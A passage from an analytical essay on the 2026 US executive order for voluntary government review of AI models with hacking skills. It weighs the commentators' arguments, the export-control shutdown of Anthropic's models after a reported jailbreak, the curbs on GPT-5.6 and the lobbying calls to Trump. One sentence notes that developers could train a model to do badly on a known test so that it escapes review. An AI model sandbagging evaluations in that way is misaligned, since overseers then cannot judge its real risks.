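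They also thought that dropping the order could hurt the industry it was supposed to help. Large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may put off using new models if they cannot tell whether the models expose them to serious risks.

They mainly warn about what would follow an attack. Suppose a developer publicly releases a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on a large scale, and someone uses it. With no procedure in place, the White House would have to invent one under immense political pressure. They say the choice is between rules that people can debate now and rules that are "indiscriminate and panicked later". Days before the canceled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures aligned with Trump's movement had already urged him to require testing of advanced models.

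Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that the order had costs:

- A lab that took part could release its model later than a rival that did not, perhaps for a small gain in security.
- The government might not have enough staff for the reviews. They cite Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months.
- Officials could use a secret benchmark and their say over trusted partners to pick winners and losers. Companies left out might be less prepared for new kinds of attack.
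- A voluntary program could become the template for a mandatory one.

They think the benefits outweigh these drawbacks but accept that "reasonable minds can differ". Their doubts about staffing concern CAISI, which the draft did not mention, but the NSA would have faced the same rush of models. They do not estimate how much a review would reduce the risk of an attack, so their case depends heavily on the prediction that a government without a procedure will overreact.

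### Did the written rule restrain officials?

Both arguments for preferring the order assume that officials will behave better under a weak written rule than under none. If they don't, the order would leave the case-by-case dealing unchanged. Events in the weeks after June 2 mostly count against this assumption.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials had learned, reportedly from Amazon, of a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards. The government did not publish its letter to Anthropic (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), so outsiders had to rely mainly on the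 company's description of it.

According to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, the government asked Anthropic on June 12 to take Fable down voluntarily. Anthropic replied that the concern was misplaced, and the government imposed the export controls that same day. It lifted the last of them on June 30. The episode strongly supports his view that a lab cannot safely refuse, but it is one case, and Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

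Two weeks later, officials asked a second company, OpenAI, to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that by June 26 the model appeared to be going to only a small set of American companies. He added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

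The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls these actions "a stark contradiction" of the disclaimer in the June order. They do contradict its spirit, but the disclaimer states only that nothing in its own section authorizes a licensing requirement. It does not stop officials from using a different law. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on export control rules, which let it require a company to get a license by sending it a letter, with no public comment beforehand. Ball and Frazier had not considered export controls in their May survey of the president's powers.

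The June order's review process did not get a fair test, however, because it did not yet exist when Commerce sent its letter. Agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to build it. A working process might have helped with the Fable dispute. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, while Anthropic said it had exposed a handful of minor flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Testers could have compared the models on the same task before anyone shut one down.

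The disclaimer did have some effect on what officials would say in public. On July 8, after Axios reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions on GPT-5.6, a White House official cited the June order and replied, "No such permission is required or granted." By then OpenAI had already held back its general release for about two weeks. Another developer could quote that statement the next time officials ask for a delay, but an official can also use it to deny responsibility for a delay that the government requested.

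The shutdown also contradicted the Lawfare article, in which Frazier and Rozenshtein had described voluntary action as the upper limit. Seventeen days later, the government went far beyond it. Their prediction of overreach has held up better, since officials acted hastily after only a tester's demonstration, without any attack. On June 15, Rozenshtein called for Congress to create "meaningful standards and a defined process" if Washington was going to switch models on and off.

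Mowshowitz similarly wrote that day that, without a good way to act prepared in advance, the government might act in a "haphazard, deeply destructive way". One possible benefit, he thought, was that people could no longer claim the government would never shut down a model. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, Mowshowitz (2026) also allowed that the White House might prove right about the danger, though he thought this unlikely.

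Officials controlled access to Mythos before there was an order, and to Fable and GPT-5.6 after Trump signed one. The June order does not appear to have restrained them in its first weeks. It set no public standard for an acceptable model, and companies could not enforce its terms in court. A law with a public standard and terms that companies could enforce might restrain officials, but what happened in June is little evidence that a weaker text does.

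### How their complaint differs from Kelly's

Frazier and Rozenshtein end by writing that American AI policy will stay "dependent on whomever the president happened to talk to last", which is very close to Kelly's line about billionaires on the phone. Like Kelly, they also reason that if even this order was too much, stronger measures have little chance.

But Kelly is objecting to billionaires' influence. His complaint would not have applied if a union leader or a safety researcher had talked Trump out of signing, while Frazier and Rozenshtein could have published almost the same article. They also defend a voluntary review on its merits. Kelly would prefer something stronger, but Frazier doubts that existing law lets a president require tests.

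Kelly sees technology executives controlling the president, while Mowshowitz expects the president to control the companies, a worry that puts him closer to Mark Warner. The industry was also less united than Kelly's account suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order, and Mowshowitz quotes Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the newsletter Transformer, who said that many people in the White House and the industry were "very, very angry" with Sacks. Kelly and Mowshowitz can both be right, because a president with no fixed procedure can take one executive's advice in May and shut down another's product in June.

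## Hard Fork and Transformer: powerful models force governments to act

Kelly, Mowshowitz and Lawfare focused on who could sway the president. The newsletter Transformer and the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork put more weight on what AI models can do. They think that once a model can break into the software that banks and hospitals run on, a government has to respond, whatever its officials used to believe and whoever is lobbying them.

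Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, hosted Hard Fork with the journalist Kevin Roose. Newton recalls in *What was Hard Fork?* (2026) that they had expected to make a show about cryptocurrency, but OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after their first episodes in the fall of 2022. They made the show at the New York Times until September 2026, when they announced a new podcast with NPR.

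The Hard Fork episode of May 15, 2026, came out six days before Trump called off the signing. The hosts argued that the administration's stance on AI had not held up in practice. The show notes, The New York Times' *A.I. Safety Is So Back + Mythos Mayhem with Nikesh Arora*, describe a discussion of why the administration "seems to be changing its tune on A.I. safety" and mention only a "potential" executive order. Arora, who runs the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, joined the hosts to discuss the race to secure the internet. The suggested reading includes a Times article on how much experts disagreed about the danger of Mythos.

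### The stance before Mythos

Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which in Newton's view effectively ended the safety testing requirement.

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, warned that too much regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off, and suggested that AI companies asking for rules might want to crush future competitors. Other officials spoke in similar terms. David Sacks complained of a "doomer industrial complex", using a dismissive word for people who fear disaster from AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

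Vance's speech broke with several years of cooperation between governments. In late 2024, government safety institutes from several countries had met in San Francisco to compare their ideas of what makes a model safe. A speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The real AI race isn't about models, it's about compute* called 2025 "kind of a dead year for safety." He thought that even in March 2026, Trump's officials would have found it crazy to suggest that they would soon try to hold back an American model.

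When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he said that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In July the White House released its AI Action Plan, about 180 days after Trump told his staff to seek ways to achieve what Lawfare described as "AI dominance". Late in the year Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which CSIS discussed in its podcast *Trump Signs EO Targeting State AI Laws*. By April 2026, officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills that would have imposed safety and transparency rules on AI companies.

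Lutnick renamed the institute but did not close it, so the administration kept a small testing program running even while its officials ridiculed the reasons for having one.

### Newton's explanation

Newton had made the case on May 5, ten days before the episode, in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials who had mocked the idea of reviewing models before release were now discussing it, a change Newton attributed to Mythos. The government had come to believe that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws was a national security risk.

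His best evidence is how the administration treated Anthropic. The administration was defending in court its decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and one group of officials was working to phase out Anthropic's models within six months. Another group was trying to get Mythos to more agencies, and the National Security Agency was already using it to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Officials would have had little reason to undercut their own legal position if they had thought Mythos's abilities were mostly marketing.

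Newton states at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The disclosure matters because a story in which Anthropic's product forces a hostile government to change its mind flatters the company. The conflict of interest is most relevant to his judgment that the danger was real, but tests of Mythos run by the British government, not Anthropic, support that judgment. He relies on Times reporters for the account of what officials were planning.

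He overstates how far policy had moved. He writes that the industry now faced something "awfully similar" to the rules under Biden, because Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to early government testing. But these three had volunteered, whereas Biden's order had instructed companies to test their models and share the results.

The officials' concern was also narrower than AI safety as a whole. In *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar* (Nusca, 2026), the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman called the change a "policy pirouette" but noted that officials justified it by citing immediate security risks. They said less about AI ethics or threats to human survival, which had been a strong focus under Biden. A test of hacking skills would do little to address the worry that AI could escape human control. Goldman also quoted Rob van der Veer, the chief AI officer of a software consultancy, who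 thought that vetting could push developers to make their models more resilient but that the models would "remain fragile" however much they were tested.

Newton says the White House was under pressure not only from Mythos but also from the public backlash against data centers, which was setting the administration against its own voters. He also says the administration's promise to "get rich and beat China" had persuaded few people outside venture capital. Some Republicans had become uneasy about AI well before Mythos. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on AI regulation, Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* described nervousness on the right about what might go wrong. The party was therefore already divided when Mythos appeared, and it is hard to say how much the model would have changed if the party had been united.

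### Transformer's argument

Transformer published *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* on June 3, the day after Trump signed the June order. The article concludes that "you can't not regulate AI." It argues that the case for regulating advanced AI had rested for years on a prediction that models would become powerful enough to threaten national security and that governments would then need rules for them. The loudest opponents of regulation denied that models would get that far. According to the article, Mythos proved them wrong, so even a president who had promised to leave the industry alone had to act.

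Transformer quotes opponents of AI regulation to show how much their position had weakened. Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had argued that regulation would bring a worse tyranny than the Communists and Fascists of the 20th century had imagined. By June, Senator Ted Cruz, who had long dismissed AI risks, was urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk", and the industry's political fund had begun to endorse regulation. Opponents had direct access to the president and the most sympathetic administration they could hope for, but Transformer thought that what the models could do had still "mattered more than anything" the opponents could do.

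The article also concedes that Trump is "capricious" and could easily change his mind again. It accepts that the order was voluntary, covered only hacking and did not specify what would follow a bad test result. It expects that the government will soon need something similar for biological risks. It also acknowledges that the next steps might prove too weak, or too strict, as opponents of regulation had long warned.

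"Inevitable" and "capricious" are compatible if Trump could choose only when to act, but Transformer's own evidence gives him a larger role. It attributes the change among Republicans to Trump's "cult of personality", which obliges others to follow once he has decided. If Cruz moved because Trump had, his conversion is evidence of Trump's hold on the party but very weak evidence about Mythos. Cruz could switch back out of the same loyalty if Trump reversed himself.

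Transformer is also too quick to say that Mythos made the opponents' "entire argument collapse". Mythos badly damaged the claim that dangerous models would never arrive, but Vance had also warned that rules would slow a young industry and that established companies would use them against rivals. A model's skill at hacking cannot show whether he was right about either. Neil Chilson's worry about favoritism and Dean Ball's objections to the order do not depend on thinking that AI is harmless.

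### Hard Fork after the cancellation

The view that reality had caught up with the administration looked badly timed on May 21, less than a week after the episode. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that an order so deferential to the industry "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) treated the collapse as a sign that Washington could not agree on even modest safeguards and was falling well behind Europe and Asia.

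Hard Fork's hosts might have meant that officials could no longer believe the risks were imaginary, or that policy would change as a result. The cancellation could disprove the prediction about policy without disproving the claim about beliefs, because people can accept that a model is dangerous and still oppose a particular way of dealing with it.

Most of what happened that week fits a real change in beliefs. Trump said he was afraid of losing the lead over China, not that Mythos was harmless. His reason was close to Vance's warning about killing an industry and had nothing to do with "hand-wringing". Of the three White House camps Politico described, two wanted some kind of safeguard. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) attributes the account to two senior officials who asked for anonymity. Both ends of the debate worried about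 China. According to Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, Sacks and his allies feared losing ground to it, while Pete Hegseth's camp feared that it could take technology like Mythos for itself.

Some disbelief remained, though. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that "the whole thing was unnecessary" and "just something doomers wanted", and that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". One anonymous source is weak evidence about a whole administration, but it shows that someone close to the decision still talked as Sacks had in 2025.

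The prediction about policy also did better than it seemed to on May 21. Some policies had changed before there was any order to sign. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models, the NSA was using Mythos, and the White House was resisting wider access to it. None of these changes depended on Trump's signature, and he did not reverse them when he canceled the ceremony. He then signed the June order less than two weeks after the postponement, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026), so the people who took the cancellation as proof of permanent paralysis were wrong.

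Newton's column contains more specific forecasts, which had a mixed record by mid-June, judging by the news in Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

- He thought Trump's effort to block most state AI laws had become even less likely to succeed. The White House was still pursuing it, and was negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn over a package that would trade child safety rules for limits on state laws.
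- He expected a push for tighter controls on exports of powerful chips to China. Advocacy groups did push for them, but the administration reportedly decided against adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to its export blacklist, partly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.
- He hoped, without much confidence, that the United States would work with its allies on a shared strategy. Leaders at the G7 summit did discuss a "trusted access" scheme for the most capable models, largely because they had just seen Washington cut foreigners off from one.

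Officials' new beliefs about hacking had not changed their views on the rest of AI policy. They could worry about Mythos and still hold their earlier views on state laws, and their concern about China could lead them to support either stricter or looser export controls.

### What could count against "inevitable"

Transformer called the order inevitable after the outcome was known. Mowshowitz took more of a risk by predicting something like it in early May, but by May 28, five days before the signing, even he had given up on the language about testing models. If a close observer could give up on it that late, it was at least not obvious that Trump had to sign.

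Mythos was just as dangerous on May 21, when Trump refused to sign, as on June 2, when he signed, so the danger cannot explain both decisions. It can explain why the issue kept coming back to him, but not why he refused, why he changed his mind, or why the government's access was cut from 90 days to 30.

Biden's order also counts against Transformer's thesis, because it required testing in 2023, when models were far worse at hacking, whereas Trump's officials waited until Mythos. How dangerous a model must be before officials act therefore seems to depend on their beliefs. Growing capabilities may eventually lead almost any government to act, in which case a modest version of the thesis would hold. But the two orders came two and a half years apart, a long time in AI, and ideology plausibly explains much of that gap.

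Officials also did not treat similarly capable models alike, as they would have if capabilities drove policy directly. GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking as Mythos, yet it was on public sale while the White House was telling Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. The shutdown of Fable in June fits that idea even less well. According to Transformer's account a week later, the Commerce Department and CAISI had reportedly tested Fable before its release, and nobody had told Anthropic to hold it back. Officials became alarmed afterward, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised his researchers' findings on a call scheduled for another purpose. An independent security expert thought the findings were not very concerning. The government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models.

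Government testers had therefore already examined the model without stopping it, and officials acted only after hearing from an executive. This looks more like Kelly's complaint about billionaires on the phone than a government responding to its own test results, although here the call led to a restriction. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, said he could not tell whether the administration was acting on security concerns, dislike of Anthropic or both. The White House was already annoyed that Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials said had ties to China.

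The Fable case does support Transformer on one point. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei protested that the export controls would keep the model off the market, Lutnick reportedly answered, "That's the point." A year earlier, Lutnick had promised innovators that standards would no longer limit them, which makes him a good example of what Transformer calls a "begrudging regulator". Hashim hoped that the chaos would be useful, and there were early signs that it might be. Anthropic and the White House were reportedly working on common benchmarks for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, was preparing a bill to require testing of frontier models.

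The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) gives a more complicated explanation than Transformer's. It describes the June order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition of the risks, and it also blames weakened agencies and the influence of outside interests. This explanation fits the events of May and June better because it allows for both a danger that officials could not ignore and lobbying that changed their response. It is also harder to disprove, since almost any decision could result from some mixture of those pressures.

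Transformer's claim could be tested more fairly if it had a deadline and a definition of "regulate". If any response to a dangerous model counts, including a spy agency using it to repair government networks, the claim is probably true but unsurprising. If only lasting rules for developers count, a voluntary order that the next president can revoke is weak support. By September Trump had also returned to what Basu, in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026), calls an "accelerationist AI doctrine", which counts against the claim. Jack Clark's April forecast suggests a harder test. He expected Chinese models with skills like those of Mythos to be free to download between mid-2027 and early 2028. If they arrive on schedule and Washington still has no binding rules for its own developers, it will be hard to argue that capable models force governments to regulate.

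## The case for dropping the order

Some critics of the order accepted that Mythos was dangerous. According to *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Dean Ball opposes almost all regulation of technology but makes an exception for catastrophic risks from AI. In early May he had co-written a New York Times editorial calling for guardrails on AI development. Yet when Trump signed the June order, Ball called it a "small-medium sized" mistake and its benefit "barely articulable".

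Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who usually disagree, had both thought this particular regime was probably worse than nothing. Kokotajlo is hardly a defender of the industry, having left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. Mowshowitz found their verdict plausible because nobody seemed to have thought very hard about the regime's design.

### Ninety days and a lead of six to nine months

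Trump and David Sacks worried most about speed. Sacks said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A full 90-day review would take up a third to a half of that lead. Fortune (2026) says Sacks sees the race as potentially existential. If it is, even a small chance of losing would matter a great deal.

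But the May draft would have delayed only the release of models. A developer could have used its new model internally and started on the next one while the agencies ran their tests. If every American release slipped by 90 days, the lead in products on the market would shrink once, from 6–9 months to 3–6 months, but the lead inside the laboratories would not necessarily shrink.

Ball has a better explanation of how delay could do lasting damage. In a June 26 essay that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that labs have only a few months after a release to earn back what a model cost, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall. If that period lasted four months, a lab that cooperated and spent three of them in review while its rivals did not would have one month left. It would lose much less if its American rivals waited equally long, because their next models would also come out late.

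SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* quotes Ball's prediction that the government's approach "will break the AI industry within three to six months". He was writing about the limits on GPT-5.6, not the May draft. Officials lifted those limits after about two weeks, so his prediction did not get a fair test.

Sacks also thought that fast releases could improve security. In late April he praised OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 widely available, writing that it "may be the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use", as Ball recalls in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. While a model is with federal agencies, a hospital's security staff cannot use it to find flaws in their own systems. A technology industry source asked Axios whether the 90-day window would also stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests.

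Neil Chilson's observation that developers had released six models in three months shows how quickly reviews could pile up. On average, a new model would arrive every 15 days. If each stayed for the full 90 days, the agencies would receive the sixth on day 75, before they had finished with the first. From then on they would always have six reviews open. The average number open is the length of a review divided by the time between arrivals:

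| Length of each review | If all six models qualify | If only two of the six qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 6 | 2 |
| 30 days | 2 | 0.7 |
| 14 days | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Some companies had asked for the 14-day window. A longer window would not necessarily mean more testing. A single team working on one model at a time would have to finish each of the six in 15 days to keep up, whether the rules allowed 30 days or 90. To test every model for 90 days, the government would need six teams with rare skills. With fewer teams, models would spend most of the window waiting to be tested.

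The pile-up would be smaller if minor updates did not have to wait, and the order's drafters had assured Sacks that they would not. After accepting the June order, Sacks said it was meant only for a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. By that standard, perhaps one or two of Chilson's six models would have qualified.

But the text does not guarantee this. A model qualifies if its hacking ability is above a threshold, no matter how little it improves on the previous model. As ordinary models get better, more of them will qualify, including minor updates, unless the NSA keeps raising the threshold.

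Ball also asked what the intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer. Project Glasswing's early results offer a partial answer. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%, by late May, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes. Defenders had had about seven weeks by then, so 30 days looks short, though the clearinghouse might have helped them use the time better. Sacks could cite these numbers as evidence that a brief review achieves little, but they also support giving defenders a longer head start.

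The speed argument is therefore a valid objection to routine 90-day reviews, and cutting the window to 30 days largely addressed it. But the May draft would not necessarily have set the country back three months, because companies could have offered less time or none, provided that the review was really voluntary.

### Would a voluntary review stay voluntary?

Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* reports that Sacks feared the arrangement might one day become mandatory. The Washington Post's editorial board called Trump's decision "prudent". It thought a review limited to cybersecurity could easily have expanded to cover "more nebulous 'safety' concerns favored by advocacy groups", in a passage quoted by Robert Wright's newsletter, Nonzero.

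There was good reason to worry that review would become mandatory. On the day of the cancellation, Mitchell reported in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (2026) that some officials wanted labs to submit models for review as a condition of government contracts, and others wanted mandatory vetting of all new models. Supporters of compulsion had lost the argument over the text, but some people were still pushing for a mandatory scheme during the negotiations over the June order, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

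The order would also have given them something to build on. A supporter of mandatory review wrote in Just Security that the June version "builds the scaffolding that a workable mandatory regime would need". The most important piece is a government test for whether a model has become dangerous, because officials would have trouble deciding which models needed a license without one. Once such a test was in use, a later president or Congress could make the existing process compulsory.

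The best reply to this case is clause 3(c), the draft's bar on licensing. According to Axios, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for such language. But his boss, Kevin Hassett, had compared AI review to FDA review.

The clause answers the objection that the May draft was itself a license, but it does much less to answer Sacks's worry about what would come later. Even with the clause in force, an agency could put a review requirement in its contracts. The drafters could have made drift harder by giving the program an end date or requiring Congress to approve any expansion, but a president could still have removed those limits with another order.

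Ball had warned that the June order created a licensing regime in practice. On June 26 he wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that this analysis "has proven correct", citing the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6. But the government acted against Fable before the review existed, as Ball had acknowledged ten days earlier in *Leviathan Waking*. It could also have used export controls even if Trump had never signed the order.

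GPT-5.6 is somewhat better evidence for drift, since OpenAI limited the model at the government's request after showing officials what it could do. But the threat of export controls may explain more of that decision than the order does. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic.

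Officials did move toward something like licensing within weeks, as the critics had feared. But they did not need the voluntary review to do so, so dropping the order would probably not have stopped them. This is the main weakness in calling the regime worse than nothing.

### A secret test run by an intelligence agency

Ball's objection to secrecy applies even if the review stays voluntary. Most people who work at AI labs have no security clearance. When Trump signed the June order, Ball wrote that if the threshold is classified, researchers will not know whether the model they are training falls under it. The public could not tell whether officials had set the threshold sensibly or applied it equally to every company.

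24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) reports that Ball saw classified testing by the intelligence agencies as a step toward "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated". According to SmarterX, he reasons that bad outcomes would be more likely because the few people with access would already be among the most economically and politically powerful in the country. His position differed from that of OpenAI, which had recently hired him and had supported the order.

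Chilson found two openings for favoritism in the June text. It sets no firm deadline for the government to decide whether a model qualifies, or to advise on which trusted partners should get the model after the review. An official who wanted to help one company could delay answering its rival without ever rejecting the rival's model. If Ball is right about how briefly a model makes money, a delay of a few weeks could hurt the rival. The rival could legally release its model without an answer, but it might not dare to.

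The process could also favor large companies without anyone intending it. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed much of the June order in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), but warned that classified benchmarks and federal determinations could become gatekeeping that benefits incumbents. A big developer can hire former officials with clearances to deal with the NSA, while a start-up probably can't. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was harsher, calling the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" in comments reported by Tech Policy Press.

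John and Andy Schlafly, sons of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, make a populist version of this argument in Townhall's *Trump Rejects EO on AI*. They call the May draft "a Deep State doozy" that would have made the Department of War a "Big Brother" over new AI. They say voluntary government programs usually become mandatory, and that a corrupt federal bureaucracy should have no authority over AI. Unlike Sacks, they do not side with the AI industry, and their column also complains about data centers and job losses and opposes any taxpayer subsidy for AI.

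The Schlaflys are wrong that the draft would have prioritized prosecuting "anyone who uses AI". It was aimed at people who use AI to break into computers. They are also wrong that the federal government has never supervised an emerging industry, since civilian nuclear power developed under federal licensing. Their concern about the military is better founded, because the NSA is part of the Department of War. They warned that the department might take control of AI developments by declaring them national security risks. Less than three weeks later, a different department, Commerce, did something close to that with Fable.

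Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because developers who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. But Samuel Hammond, Ball's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, explained how the government could protect the questions without keeping everything else secret. The NSA could write a private test and let developers submit their models to it through a portal, while civilians at CAISI kept the central role in evaluation. Labs already publish results on biological and hacking risks without disclosing every question.

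Hammond was glad that Trump signed the June order, and his proposal shows that the government could have reviewed models without so much secrecy. By proposing it, he also concedes that Ball was right about the order's design. Frazier and Rozenshtein reply that informal access would be even more opaque. That is also a reason to prefer the order to no order, but it does not justify the order's classified threshold or lack of deadlines.

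Chilson did not go as far as Ball. He thought the June order might be an improvement because he also distrusted informal decisions. The objection to secrecy has held up best. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished its framework for the review in early August and declined to publish it.

### Giving this administration the models

Wright did not welcome the cancellation. He writes that if he had to choose between the AI safety advocates and the Silicon Valley accelerationists, he "wouldn't hesitate" to side with the advocates. But he was frightened by a risk in the order that Sacks had not mentioned, which was that the government would have to obtain a model with exceptional hacking skills to review it, and could then use the model itself.

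Ordinary regulation, such as inspecting car emissions, can be slow or overzealous, but it does not give the agency a weapon. Wright imagines Pete Hegseth using Mythos to shut down Cuba's power grid, or the administration breaking into Chinese infrastructure so aggressively that Beijing responds rashly, or a future model flooding social media with persuasive bots before an American election. He calls these examples "pretty fanciful", but says the administration's attacks on Venezuela and Iran leave him not fully confident that it would act lawfully.

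The NSA's part in the review makes the worry more plausible. An unpatched flaw is useful for spying, so the agency would have a reason to keep some of the flaws a model found secret. The draft's confidentiality rules would have protected the developer's secrets and intellectual property, but not a third party whose computers the agency wanted to enter.

Other critics feared that the administration would abuse its discretion at home. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee. That would stretch the purpose of the partner stage, which was to help protect critical infrastructure, but outsiders might never learn of it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the June order as a continuation of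 Trump's usual way of governing through broad executive discretion.

The most effective reply to Wright is his own point that the administration already had Mythos and officials could ask for the next model privately. The cancellation therefore removed a possible source of early access to future models but did little to reduce the danger he describes.

A contract might do more. According to a report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic and the administration were finalizing an agreement in late May to let spy agencies use the company's tools, and officials said it would bar the agencies from using the model on Americans' data. If the agencies kept to it, that would address some of the domestic abuses Wright fears, but it would do nothing for Cuba or China.

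Wright's distrust is a good argument for limiting what the government may do with a model it is testing, but a weaker one for having no review, and he does not use it that way. He thinks leaving AI unregulated could also be catastrophic, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon that started a pandemic. Ball has since proposed that the government certify private auditors, who would check whether labs follow their own safety plans. In principle, outsiders could then examine a lab's work without the lab handing its model to a spy agency. Paul Roetzer, the chief executive of SmarterX, asks who would do the auditing when the labs pay enormous sums to the few people qualified for it.

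## Did the phone calls decide the matter?

Kelly accused Trump of dropping the order for a bad reason, but the arguments for dropping it could be sound even if Kelly is right. He wrote on May 22 that Trump had backed down when "powerful billionaires got him on the phone". At that point, Kelly had little evidence beyond a day of press reports based on anonymous sources.

### Who called, and when

Four outlets did their own reporting on the calls. Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) put Sacks at the center. The Washington Post's account, which an Indian newspaper reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), added Musk and Zuckerberg, as did Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* and Axios.

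| Account | Who intervened | When | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues (Politico) | Sacks, with some opposition from other industry leaders | Sacks raised concerns Wednesday night and called Trump Thursday morning | Three for Sacks's role, one of them for the Thursday call; one for the other leaders |
| *Silicon override* (Washington Post) | Sacks, Musk, Zuckerberg and others | Sacks before the decision; Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon, after it | Three for the warnings, one for the sequence |
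| Axios | Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg | Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | Number not given |
| Semafor | Sacks, Musk, Zuckerberg and others | No times | Number not given |

The evidence about Sacks is the strongest. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". Two other people said the postponement came after he voiced the industry's concerns to Trump, and one of the Post's sources gave the same order of events. Politico and the Post may have spoken to some of the same people, so their sources should not be added together. Officials who had spent weeks on the order also had a motive to blame Sacks, who had surprised them. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

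Two of Politico's sources said Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and that federal reviews would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. The Post adds that he warned of abuse by a future administration. The officials who had drafted the order answered that a future administration would not be bound by it. That is true, but a future president could still keep the program and expand it.

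The evidence about Musk and Zuckerberg is much weaker. Axios reported that they spoke with Trump before the cancellation. But the only person who gave the Post a sequence of events said that Trump decided to postpone after talking with Sacks and other industry leaders, and spoke with Musk and Zuckerberg that afternoon. Trump then told his staff that the order could not move forward.

Musk called the Post's story false. In an AFP report carried by Hong Kong's The Standard, he said he still did not know what was in the order and that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said Zuckerberg, too, spoke to Trump only after that decision. Both had an interest in denying the story, but the Post's own source supports them on the timing. If that source is right, the two men's calls may have helped make the postponement indefinite, but they did not cause the cancellation.

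Musk and others could have influenced Trump through other people. Semafor's sources said the campaign succeeded because they appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office. Kahn also mentions reported attempts to get Vance's staff to raise concerns with Trump. Musk's denial covers only his own conversation with the president, but if he did not know what the order contained, he is unlikely to have lobbied anyone about its details.

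Later accounts made the story sound more certain than the original reporting did. An unnamed source told Axios that only "doomers" wanted the order. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* attributed the remark to a government official and Tech Policy Press attributed it to Sacks, though Axios had identified the source as neither.

### Had Sacks agreed to the order?

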